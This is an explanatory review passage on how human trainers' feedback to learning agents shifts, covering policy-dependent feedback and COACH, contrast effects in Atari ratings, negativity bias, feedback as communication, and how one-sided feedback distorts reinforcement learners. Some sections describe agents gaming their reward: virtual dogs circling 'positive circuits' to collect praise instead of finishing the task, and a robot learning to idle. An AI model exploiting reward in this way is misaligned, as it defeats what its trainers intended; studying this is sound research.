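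## How standards rise as the agent improves

A trainer whose standards have risen may punish an action they used to reward. This goes further than no longer praising routine work, which the trainer may still approve of. A piano teacher, for example, might praise a beginner for getting through a piece with a few wrong notes, but criticise the same performance a year later. Such feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that the feedback for an action changes with how well the agent has been behaving. It could make a trainer look more negative even as the agent improves.

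### One step, three histories

The main evidence comes from the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. They told online workers that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching the yellow square, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. Each worker then marked three runs. The dog behaved in one of these ways in the first two runs, but always took the detour in the third. The researchers had programmed every run in advance, so the marks had no effect on the dog.

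They then compared how people marked the first step of the third run, on the slider from −50 to 50:

| First two runs | Mean mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (the same detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group's marks were significantly higher than those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. People tended to reward the step if the dog had previously walked through the green squares, and to punish it otherwise. But the first group's mean is so far below its median that some people in it must have punished the step.

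Fatigue cannot explain the difference, because all three groups had marked two runs before the one that mattered.

### The resemblance to an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' explanation is that people mark an action by its advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does. In the earlier example with points, the route through the green squares had a return of −4, the detour 2 and the shortest safe route 4. If a dog that starts on a route always finishes it, the first step of the detour has these advantages:

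- 2 − (−4) = 6 for a dog that usually walks through the green squares
- 2 − 2 = 0 for a dog that usually takes the detour
- 2 − 4 = −2 for a dog that usually takes the shortest safe route

This gives the right sign for the first and last groups. But it predicts a mark of about 0 for the dog that kept taking the detour, which got the harshest marks on average. People may have compared it with the shortest route, which they knew a dog could learn. They may also have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback on the same step twice. In either case, they were holding the dog to a higher standard than its usual behaviour.

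The advantage also shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose a dog now avoids the green squares and takes the shortest route with probability p and the detour otherwise. Its usual return is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. The advantage of the shortest route is therefore 2(1 − p), and that of the detour is −2p:

| Chance of taking the shortest route | Advantage of the shortest route | Advantage of the detour |
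|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 |

A fully competent dog gets no reward for doing the right thing and is punished for anything else. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach. Behaviour analysts deliberately reduce praise for an action as the learner adopts it, and reward a half-right action only until the learner can do better. With this approach, the trainer has less to do as the agent improves and does not need to announce when training is over.

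### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. If human feedback is already an advantage, a person can take the critic's place.

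In the simplest version, the agent stores a preference, θ, for each action in each situation. It is more likely to choose actions with higher preferences. After it takes action a and receives feedback f, it changes its preferences by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a) / π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent would choose the action it took, and ∇π(a) describes how that probability would change if each preference rose slightly. The learning rate α sets the size of each update. Dividing by π(a) compensates for the agent having more chances to learn about actions it takes more often.

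With only two actions, the preference for the chosen one changes by α × f × (1 − π(a)), and the preference for the other changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the trainer's feedback is exactly the advantage:

1. A beginner is equally likely to take the shortest route and the detour. It takes the shortest route and receives 1. Its preference for that route rises by 0.25 and its preference for the detour falls by 0.25, which makes the shortest route 62% likely next time.
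2. A competent dog takes the shortest route 99% of the time. When it does so again, it receives 0.02. Its preferences change by only 0.0001, so its behaviour stays practically the same.
3. The same competent dog takes the detour and receives −1.98. Its preferences change by 0.98, and the chance of another detour falls from 1% to about 0.14%.

The competent dog therefore learns almost entirely from rare punishments. It doesn't need praise to keep doing the right thing, because a mark of 0 doesn't change its preferences.

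With COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. TAMER instead learns to predict the trainer's feedback, so when praise fades, a reward can make the rewarded action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the robot had predicted for staying still, so that prediction fell below the one for driving forward.

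MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the algorithms on a simulated grid, using three kinds of artificial feedback. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, while 29% of TAMER runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts. When the feedback marked actions as right or wrong, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The better algorithm therefore depends on how people give feedback, which the simulation could not show. COACH also learned five behaviours on the wheeled robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved.

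The original algorithm can also settle on the wrong policy because it ignores the discount factor, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). Their version gives less weight to feedback later in an episode. They proved that it converges, though possibly only to a local optimum, whether the trainer gives advantages, right-or-wrong marks or the task's own numerical reward.

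### A negativity bias that grows with competence

A trainer with two buttons cannot give a reward as small as 0.02. The version of COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), for instance, accepts only −1, 0 and 1 as feedback, so the trainer would have to express a shrinking advantage by rewarding correct actions less often.

In the two-route example, a trainer could do this by rewarding the shortest route with probability 1 − p and punishing the detour with probability p. On average, the marks would then be exactly half the advantages. When the dog takes the shortest route 10% of the time, the reward rate a is 0.9 and the punishment rate b is 0.1. When it does so 90% of the time, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. Although the trainer wants the same behavior throughout, they shift from rewarding much more readily than punishing to having a strong negativity bias.

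This change would not show up in the totals. Over 100 runs, the trainer would give an average of nine rewards and nine punishments at either stage. The average advantage of an agent's actions is always zero, because its actions cannot on average be better than its own average.

If trainers' feedback matched each action's exact advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, reward and punishment should balance out. But trainers in the earlier Sophie's Kitchen, Tetris and mountain car experiments mostly gave more reward than punishment. They may have judged the agent against a lower standard, or added praise for other reasons. The rat-chasing experiments also count against a strict version of this theory, because very few people who rewarded most correct moves stopped doing so as the dog improved.

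*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still cites the 2017 experiment for the claim that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence. The experiment supports this, but it measured only one step after two runs and did not track whether trainers' standards changed as an agent learned from their feedback.

### Ratings of Atari players

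People may also mark a mediocre action harshly because something better has distorted their judgement of it, which psychologists call a contrast effect. *Yesterday’s Reward is Today’s Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested for this effect in six randomised studies with 900 online workers, 150 in each. The workers watched recordings of programs playing Atari games and rated each game from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent).

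The researchers had three groups of people rate a moderately good player, one that scored about half of what the best program could. One group saw this player first, another had already watched and rated a program that had barely begun to learn, and the third had already watched and rated an expert. In all three games tested (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), people who had watched the beginner rated the moderate player significantly higher than the group that saw it first, and people who had watched the expert rated it significantly lower. Merely having seen another video cannot explain both differences, because they went in opposite directions.

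The other three studies used Pong to test the limits of the effect. When people could see the score, the expert's influence was weaker and no longer statistically significant, but the beginner's was still strong. The effect also appeared with a player from 60% of the way through training, but not with one from 80%. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the later player was too similar to the expert for people to notice a difference.

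These studies measured changes in standards, but they could not measure a negativity bias in the sense used here, because everyone had to rate every video. A lower rating is also not necessarily a punishment. In Breakout, people who had seen nothing else gave the moderate player a mean rating of 4.06, so their ratings could have fallen by a whole point and stayed above "average".

### Where the 98% figure comes from

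Ramesh and colleagues then used simulated trainers to explore how rising standards might affect a learner. They multiplied the game's points by a damping factor, which began at 1 and fell towards 0 as the agent's best score rose. At a factor of 0.2, for example, a hit worth 1 point would earn the agent only 0.2.

The factor fell either linearly or exponentially. It changed once, halfway through training, or every 2 million steps, or every time the agent set a new record. The agents trained for 10 million steps, and the researchers recorded their average game scores over the last million:

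| When the factor changed | Shape of the fall | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no damping) | None | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, halfway | Linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, halfway | Exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps | Linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps | Exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
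| Every new record | Linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every new record | Exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The reported loss of up to 98% comes from Breakout, where the score fell from 24.2 to 0.4 or less in the worst cases. The score in Beam Rider more than doubled with mild damping. A single linear change halfway through training did not reduce the score in any of the four games.

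No person gave feedback to the agents behind the 98% figure, so it does not measure the effect of human trainers. The researchers chose the damping curves themselves rather than fitting them to the workers' ratings. They also tied the damping to the agent's best score so far, so one lucky game could permanently reduce its rewards, whereas a person might relax their standards after a few bad games. Breakout never takes points away, so the simulated trainer could withhold reward for a mediocre action but not punish it.

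Some of the damage probably came from how the agents learned. They used a standard actor-critic algorithm, in which the critic learns to predict how many points the agent will receive. If it predicts 10 and the trainer then halves every reward, equally good play brings only 5 and counts as a failure until the critic adjusts. Damping rewards at every new record would repeat this problem just after the agent's best games. The simulation is therefore good evidence that falling rewards can ruin an algorithm that relies on them staying the same, but it doesn't show how often human trainers would cause this.

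### Useful comparison or distorted judgement

The advantage theory and the contrast effect make similar predictions, but they call for different responses from the learner. If a low mark means that the learner usually does better, the learner should use the mark as it is. If the mark is low only because the trainer has just seen something impressive, the learner should correct for that. Correcting feedback that really is an advantage would remove useful information.

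Neither experiment distinguishes between these explanations. The dog behaved the same way in its first two runs, so its usual behaviour was also its most recent behaviour. In the Atari studies, a viewer who thought both videos showed the same player learning could have been giving relative feedback.

A better experiment would have the dog's usual and recent behaviour predict opposite feedback. Suppose the dog walks through the green squares nine times and then takes the shortest safe route once. Its average return is −3.2, so a detour on the next run has an advantage of 5.2 and should earn a reward. If people compare the detour only with the previous run, they should punish it. The predictions reverse if the dog takes the shortest safe route nine times and then walks through the green squares once. The detour then has an advantage of −1.2 but is better than the previous run.

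Researchers could also show people a different dog just before the run they have to mark. If people are judging the marked dog's advantage, this should make no difference, because the other dog's behaviour does not change what the marked dog usually does. A contrast effect would still lower their marks if the other dog did well and raise them if it did badly.

Such an experiment should also allow for judgements to move in the other direction. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) notes that studies of sports and televised singing contests have found not only contrast but also assimilation, in which a strong performance raises the rating of the next one.

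### Robots that make mistakes

More recent work suggests that people are stricter with competent robots. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it tried 64 times to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right place whenever they thought it necessary. The robot was set to succeed without help in 25% of its attempts for half of the participants, and in 75% for the other half.

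People corrected the competent robot more readily than the weak one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it less readily. People failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's attempts that were going to fail, compared with 11.3% of the weak robot's. They also unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the weak robot's. They stepped in earlier when the robot was competent, as long as its movements did not disguise where it was heading.

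Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. Alternatively, supervising the weak robot may have been more tiring, since 48 of its 64 attempts needed correcting, compared with 16 for the competent one. However, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is not what we would expect if they were getting tired. If a correction counts as a punishment, the punishment rate was about 89% with the weak robot and about 97% with the competent one. People could not reward the robots, so the experiment cannot show whether they would also have praised the competent one less.

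People also change the kind of feedback they give when a robot makes a mistake. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos of a robot preparing a salad, four of which contained errors. In one version of the study, 32 people could either mark the behaviour as good or bad or give the robot an instruction, such as to move left or open its gripper. They tended to evaluate successful attempts and give instructions after errors. A log of only the "good" and "bad" marks would make them look more positive than they were, because it would omit much of their response to errors. People were more likely to use a "bad" mark when the robot put dishwasher pods in the salad than when it made other errors. One participant explained that the robot seemed not to understand a concept, which instructions about movement could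 not fix.

Another 30 people wrote comments instead. They wrote longer comments after errors, but some pointed out minor faults in successful attempts, such as adding the ingredients in the wrong order. Others encouraged a robot that had failed. Because the videos were prerecorded and the robot did not improve, the study shows how people respond to errors but not whether their standards rise.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for changing standards in feedback that 50 people had given while agents learned to play three simple visual games. They expected people to reward exploration early and penalise it later. Their evidence is a plot in which similar behaviour received very different scores, but random inconsistency would produce the same pattern. Lower scores for similar behaviour later in training would be more convincing evidence. Time alone does not seem to make people stricter,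 since most of the online workers who unknowingly scored the same robot clips twice were more generous the second time.

Some recent methods allow for changing standards without requiring proof that they change. Ji and Chen compare scores only with others from the same five seconds, because they assume a person's standard stays about the same for that long. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the rating categories start with several grades of poor behaviour, which merge into a single "low quality" category as the agent improves.

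It may also help to give people a fixed point of comparison. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), one group of 18 people scored how well a robot made tea, from 0 to 100, and another 18 estimated how much of the task it had completed. When the robot dropped the cup onto the table without affecting the result, its final quality score averaged 63, compared with 95 for a flawless attempt. The estimates of progress were almost the same, at 89 and 92. When it dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it, the first group still gave its last step a quality score of 91, while the second put its progress at only 23. Progress has a clear beginning and end, so estimates of it should depend less on what people have come to expect, but the study did not test this with a robot that was improving.

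## Other explanations for punishing more

Rising standards can make a trainer harsher only once the agent has improved, so they cannot explain a trainer who is harsh from the start. Psychology offers several explanations that do not depend on the agent's progress. Bad events may affect people more than good ones, or punishment may seem more effective than it is. Trainers may also use feedback to communicate, choosing whatever is most informative to the learner. Or they may feel that an agent deserves blame for failing at its job but no praise for doing it. Most of the evidence is about how people treat other people, so applying it to machines requires some inference.

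### Bad events weigh more than good ones

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research on moods, relationships, learning and memory, and concluded that a bad event usually affects people more than a comparable good one. They think evolution favoured this because ignoring a danger can be fatal, while missing an opportunity may only lead to regret. They add that many good events can still outweigh a single bad one.

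Some of their evidence concerns attention. Pratto and John asked people to name the ink colour of personality words. People took longer with words for bad traits, such as "sadistic", than with words for good ones, such as "honest", which suggests that the bad meanings distracted them. They also remembered about twice as many of the bad words. The delay remained when the researchers varied how common the bad words were. In a study by Abele, people thought more about bad events than good ones whether or not they had expected the events, so surprise alone cannot explain the difference.

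Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), add that a good and a bad event together can feel worse than the sum of how each feels alone, which they call negativity dominance. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both and still feels worse than before is showing negativity dominance.

These tendencies would affect a robot's trainer in different ways. Attention would change how often the trainer responds. A trainer who notices 95% of errors but only half of right actions, and responds to 80% of what they notice, would punish 76% of errors and reward 40% of right actions, even with no reluctance to praise. This gap should be widest when the trainer is busy with something else. Greater sensitivity to bad events would make punishments stronger, which fits the finding that 13 of 14 trainers said "no" more loudly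 than "yes". Negativity dominance would matter most when a single rating covers a long stretch of behaviour. A robot that cleaned nine rooms well and broke a vase in the tenth might get a thumbs-down for the whole job.

Psychologists disagree about how general the bias is. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions, and in the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of them says that researchers have since looked for exceptions and found none. Rozin and Royzman call the bias far from universal and point to a book-length collection of positive biases. Memory may be another exception, because feelings about unpleasant events tend to fade faster than feelings about pleasant ones.

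Experiments on how people acquire likes and dislikes also give conflicting results. Baumeister and colleagues cite one in which people came to dislike flavours paired with a nasty taste, but did not come to like those paired with sugar. In-Mind describes experiments by Sperlich and Unkelbach that paired neutral shapes with pleasant or unpleasant pictures. When four shapes appeared with pleasant pictures and one with an unpleasant picture, the unpleasant picture had more influence, but when the researchers reversed the numbers, the single pleasant picture did.

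If bad events affect people strongly in large part because they are rare, trainers should react most to whatever the agent seldom does. They would praise a beginner's occasional success and punish an expert's occasional mistake. This explanation fits the results from Sophie's Kitchen better than a fixed sensitivity to bad events does, because most players gave more reward than punishment even while the robot was doing badly.

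### Why punishment seems to work

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once told a group of flight instructors that rewarding good performance works better than punishing mistakes. An experienced instructor objected that cadets he praised for a clean manoeuvre usually did worse the next time, while cadets he screamed at for a bad one usually did better. Kahneman realised that this would happen even if neither praise nor screaming had any effect.

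The reason is regression to the mean. An unusually good attempt probably involved some good luck, and an unusually bad one some bad luck, so the next attempt tends to be closer to average. Suppose a cadet's skill is worth 50 points, and luck adds 10, subtracts 10 or changes nothing, with equal probability. The instructor praises the cadet after every score of 60 and screams after every score of 40.

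- After a 60, the next score averages 50. It is lower two times in three and never higher.
- After a 40, the next score also averages 50. It is higher two times in three and never lower.

Now suppose praise really adds 3 points to the next attempt and screaming takes 3 away. Praised cadets would still fall from 60 to 53 on average, and those screamed at would still rise from 40 to 47. The instructor would think screaming helped, although it had done harm.

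An agent that explores at random can create the same illusion. Consider a virtual dog that has learned the right moves but makes a random wrong one 20% of the time. Whatever the trainer does, the dog's next move after a mistake is right 80% of the time, while its next move after a right one can be equally good or worse, but not better. A trainer who compares each move with the one before could easily conclude that punishment works and praise does not. An agent that repeats a mistake until someone corrects it would not create this illusion. If the illusion influences trainers, they should punish agents that explore at random more as they gain experience with them.

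Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested the idea in a field experiment in which subordinates' performance was entirely random. They expected leaders to learn, wrongly, that punishment was more effective than reward, and the results partly supported this. This is only weak evidence about why people training machines would punish more, because a leader can come to trust punishment without using it more.

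Several players of Sophie's Kitchen said they trusted reward more, even though the robot was erratic at first, which should have encouraged the illusion. The maze trainer who concluded that only punishment worked may have been right, if that robot was stuck in a positive circuit.

Chatbot users may be more exposed to the illusion because they complain about the worst answers, and the next answer will often be better anyway. In the test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint, and seeing it added only 19 percentage points. A user who saw only the improved answers could credit the complaint for all of them. The 70% doesn't measure regression alone, because a request to improve an answer already implies that something is wrong with it.

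### Whether punishment works better on people

The flight instructor could still have been right about his cadets. Neuroscience News' *Study Finds Punishment May Guide Behavior More Effectively Than Reward* describes an experiment by Kubanek and colleagues in which 88 students judged whether they had heard more clicks, or seen more flashes, on the left or the right. The counts were often so close that students were unsure. Students won 5 to 25 cents for a correct answer and lost 5 to 25 cents for a wrong one.

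After winning, students tended to choose the same side again, and larger wins made this more likely. After losing, they tended to switch sides, but the size of the loss made no difference. Overall, losses affected the next choice two to three times as much as wins did. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because the researchers measured which side students chose next, not whether they did better.

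Baumeister and colleagues report similar results from older experiments with children. Costantini and Hoving told some children to win as many marbles as possible. They gave others a full container and told them to lose as few as possible. The same number of marbles was at stake for both groups. The children who could lose marbles did better at walking slowly along a board and at waiting before giving an answer. Tindall and Ratliff taught 540 children to pick out a particular figure. Those who heard a loud noise after mistakes did better than those who received a token for correct answers or those who got both.

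A loud noise may be a stronger consequence than a token. The marble experiment avoids this problem, but it measured self-restraint, and most people who train agents want them to discover what to do. Baumeister and colleagues also note that textbooks often recommend reward, possibly because punishment can cause anger and disorientation.

All these experiments concern human learners, and an algorithm need not share their sensitivity to loss. COACH, for example, changes its preferences by the same amount whether an action is marked +1 or −1. Someone who has learned that punishment works on children or pets may carry the habit over to a machine on which it works no better than reward.

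### Marks as messages

A parent who gives a child a sticker may be offering an incentive, so that the child will want to earn another, or sending a message, so that the child knows what was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues found a way to tell these apart in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). It relies on positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn a learner a net reward each time around. Someone using rewards as incentives should avoid creating these circuits, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, while someone using rewards as messages has no reason to worry about them.

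Their virtual dog started in the bottom left corner of a grid of nine squares and had to reach a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and a garden covered the other four squares, so the correct route was up, up, right, right. A trainer might give +1 for each move along the path towards the house and for leaving the garden, and −1 for each move into the garden or within it. The dog could then go up, up and right, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. Each lap earns 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points, so a dog that maximizes its total points can keep circling. It would learn the route if it instead treated each +1 or −1 as feedback on the move it had just made.

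In the first experiment, which had already appeared in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 online workers marked all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog, on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). Their marks for the lap through the garden added up to 1.2 on average. The researchers also asked the workers which combinations of marks a dog would prefer to no feedback. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one circuit that a dog would want to repeat.

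People mostly used one of two strategies. Fifteen marked moves as right or wrong for reaching the house. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by walking back and forth. There was no clear difference between the physical scale (from a shock to a biscuit) and the verbal scale (from a harsh scolding to strong praise). Thirty-six of the 40 people using the physical scale created circuits, as did 35 of the 40 using the verbal one.

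The marks do not suggest a negativity bias, since their average was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. Eight of the 24 moves led towards the house along the path or out of the garden, so someone who approved of only those should have given more punishment than reward. If any step onto the path was acceptable, 12 of the moves were right, and balanced marks were fair. Of the 39 people, 25 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises to nothing, and only seven thought it would prefer nothing. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that blame hurts more than praise pleases, although the instructions had told people to treat the scale as balanced.

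Ho and colleagues then let people train agents that learned from their marks. Three experiments, with 180 people each, compared agents that treated marks as messages with agents that tried to maximise them. By the end, both kinds had learned to stay mostly on the path, but only the agents that treated marks as messages reliably learned to enter the house. The others kept collecting praise on the way. Their trainers did not cut back on praise, even though they believed their bonus depended on the agent's performance. The result was similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet.

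These experiments explain how people can create circuits without meaning to, but not why anyone would punish more than they reward. That depends on what the trainer needs to tell the learner. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a toddler who keeps trying to open a box after her mother has encouraged her and left. An incentive should lose its effect when the rewards stop, but a message can still be useful after it has been given. A trainer who thinks in terms of messages can therefore stop praising an action without expecting the learner to abandon it.

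Some marks also carry more information than others. In information theory, a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely messages carry more. If an agent is right 90% of the time, "right" carries 0.15 bits and "wrong" carries 3.3. If it is right 30% of the time, "right" carries 1.7 bits and "wrong" carries 0.5. A trainer who gave feedback only when it was informative would mostly reward beginners and punish experts.

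People do not seem to withhold praise when it carries little information. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven straight days. Their rewards for the moves leading up to the house shrank, but on the following day were still around 0.43, close to 0.5, the value for praise. By then, the dog could learn very little from the praise. This also counts against the strongest version of the routine-work hypothesis, although the interface prompted people for a response after every move, which may have kept them praising.

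A negative mark can also mean something more specific than "that was bad". Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, had 243 people guide a learner towards one of 64 objects, which differed in six features such as colour, shape and pattern. The learner's first three choices shared none, one and then two features with the target. The fourth always shared two, but which two depended on the group. People rated the fourth choice on a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good). The average was −0.27 when it kept the feature that the learner had already got right twice, and −1.32 when it replaced both earlier correct features with two new correct ones.

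The two new features would have given the learner more information, so a teacher who wanted to convey as much as possible should have praised that choice most. Sarin and Cushman suggest that people wanted to establish common ground first. A harsh mark may have meant "go back to what we had agreed on". The negative averages are not evidence of a negativity bias, because the learner chose the wrong object in all of these cases.

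### Duties and achievements

People blame a driver who runs a red light, but they don't usually thank one who stops, because drivers are obliged to stop. If people think of a machine as having a job to do, they may likewise punish its mistakes more than they reward its correct actions.

Reluctance to reward required behaviour is easy to confuse with reluctance to reward expected behaviour, but required behaviour can be unexpected if an agent often fails to do it. Suppose an unreliable robot vacuum finally returns to its dock. We would expect its owner to praise it if praise depends on surprise, but not if praise depends on doing more than the job requires. If a robot always does something extra, such as picking up toys, we would expect its owner to stop praising it in the first case and continue in the second.

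The rule could also make the same trainer seem strongly biased in one task and almost unbiased in another. Suppose someone punishes 80% of errors, and rewards 80% of right actions that go beyond the agent's duties but only 10% of those that merely fulfil them. If 90% of the right actions are duties, the trainer rewards 17% of right actions overall, so the punishment rate is almost five times the reward rate. If only 10% are duties, the reward rate is 73%, close to the punishment rate.

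Research on praise between people offers some support for the rule that people withhold praise for doing one's duty. Rozin and Royzman argue that bad acts damage someone's moral standing more than good acts repair it, and ask how many lives a murderer would have to save to make up for one murder. This shows how strongly blame can affect moral judgments, but not that people withhold praise for duty. Ho and colleagues describe findings by Meyer and others that learners can take praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they think the teacher knows their ability. Praise for an easy task may imply that the teacher expected little. The contrast between academic work and conduct in British classrooms fits the rule more directly.

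The evidence from machines is less favourable to this explanation. A workshop robot has a clear duty to keep a safe distance from people, but those who judged this in Coroiu and colleagues' experiment gave mostly positive marks, even when they chose when to respond. Many people training Ho and colleagues' dogs also praised them just for staying on the path. Perhaps people see an agent in training as a pupil and think that only a finished product has duties.

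### Games and chatbots

People mostly praise game agents but mostly complain in messages to chatbots. A general sensitivity to bad events does not explain this difference by itself, because it should affect players too. It may still contribute, because chatbot users are busy with something else and more likely to overlook successes. But if bad answers affected users more, their votes should reflect that too, and most votes are positive, which is evidence against a bias as strong as the messages suggest.

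The regression illusion is the weakest of these explanations. It should be strongest with erratic agents, but trainers in the early game experiments mostly gave rewards even though their agents were erratic. At most, it may encourage people who already complain to chatbots to keep doing so.

The idea that people use feedback to communicate fits both settings. A player teaching a beginner agent has good reason to point out its rare right moves, while a chatbot user mostly needs to say what is missing from an answer. But either praise or blame can be a useful message, so this explanation gives no firm prediction unless we know what the person wants the agent to learn or do next.

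The difference between duties and achievements could also explain the pattern, because a good move in a game looks like an achievement, while a correct answer from a chatbot is what the user expects. This explanation rests mostly on analogy so far, but researchers could test it by showing people the same robot behavior and telling half of them that a particular action is part of the robot's job and the other half that it is an extra. If people apply this distinction to machines, the first group should reward that action less often.

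## What one-sided feedback does to a reinforcement learner

A trainer may be harsh because their standards have risen, or because they see no need to praise an agent for doing its job. A learner that treats feedback as numerical reward cannot distinguish between these trainers if they give the same feedback. What it learns depends largely on whether its task can end and what reward it gets for doing nothing. Too much praise can also mislead it, and most of the experiments study this problem.

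### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose the learner counts a reward as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0, and the trainer never misjudges an action. A right action then earns a on average, and a wrong one earns −b. Each average splits into two parts:

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

−b = −(a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

The first part is the average mark from an even-handed trainer who responds to a fraction (a + b)/2 of all actions. The second part is the same for right and wrong actions. A trainer with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 therefore marks every action 0.4 lower, on average, than an even-handed trainer who responds half the time. For this learner, a negativity bias is a fixed penalty on every action, and a bias towards reward is a fixed bonus.

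*Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) explains that, in a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward changes every value by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With c = −0.4 and γ = 0.9, every value falls by 4, so the best policy does not change. A negativity bias should therefore do no lasting harm in such a task, provided that it lowers the reward for every possible action by the same amount.

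If the task can end, the effect depends on how long it lasts. Without discounting, a constant c changes the return of an episode of T steps by cT. Take the virtual dog again, with 1 point off for each step, 5 more off for each green square and 10 points for arriving. Adding a constant to every step changes which route is best:

| Added to each step | Through the green (4 steps) | Shortest safe route (6 steps) | Detour (8 steps) |
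|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −24 | −26 | −38 |
| 0 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| +2 | 4 | 16 | 18 |

Any constant below −4 makes the route through the green squares the best of the three, because that route ends the run soonest. Any constant above 1 makes the detour better than the shortest safe route. It also gives each ordinary step a positive reward, so a dog that wanders forever while staying off the green squares collects more reward than one that reaches its destination.

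Programmers often subtract a constant from the reward at each step so that the agent hurries to the goal. A trainer's negativity bias does not automatically have this effect. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a right action still earns 0.1 on average, so an agent that can avoid errors has no reason to end the task early. It has a reason only if even its best behavior earns a negative reward on average, because some errors are unavoidable or the trainer's standard is out of reach.

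### When doing nothing pays better than working

Consider a robot with a five-step job and a 10% chance of an error at each step, however well it has learned the job. Its trainer has stopped rewarding routine work, so a correct step earns 0 and an error costs 1. Without discounting, the job is worth

5 × (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1) = −0.5.

If the trainer does not punish the robot for standing still, standing still earns a return of 0. A robot that maximises its return will therefore learn to do nothing, even though the trainer was satisfied with its work nine times in ten.

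If each correct step earned 0.2, the job would be worth 5 × (0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4, and the robot would work. It breaks even when 0.9 times the reward equals 0.1, which makes the break-even reward 1/9, or about 0.11. That figure rises steeply with the error rate:

| Chance of an error per step | Break-even reward for a correct step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
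| 70% | 2.33 |

A beginner robot needs much more praise to keep working than a reliable one, which needs very little. Even when the trainer responds to right and wrong steps at the same rate, working can look worse to a beginner than standing still. If the robot gets 70% of its steps wrong and the trainer responds to 80% of both right and wrong steps, a five-step job is worth 5 × 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −1.6. The robot can still recover if it learns which steps are right, since each of those earns 0.8 on average, but it has to learn this before it settles on standing still.

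Working gives a robot a higher return than idling when pa > (1 − p)b, where p is the share of its steps that are correct, a is the rate at which the trainer rewards correct steps, and b is the rate at which the trainer punishes incorrect ones. In other words, the trainer must give more rewards than punishments. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a robot that is right 90% of the time gets the same return from working as from idling.

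The same thing can happen in a task that never ends. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if it is subtracted for every action, and the idle robot is not penalized for doing nothing.

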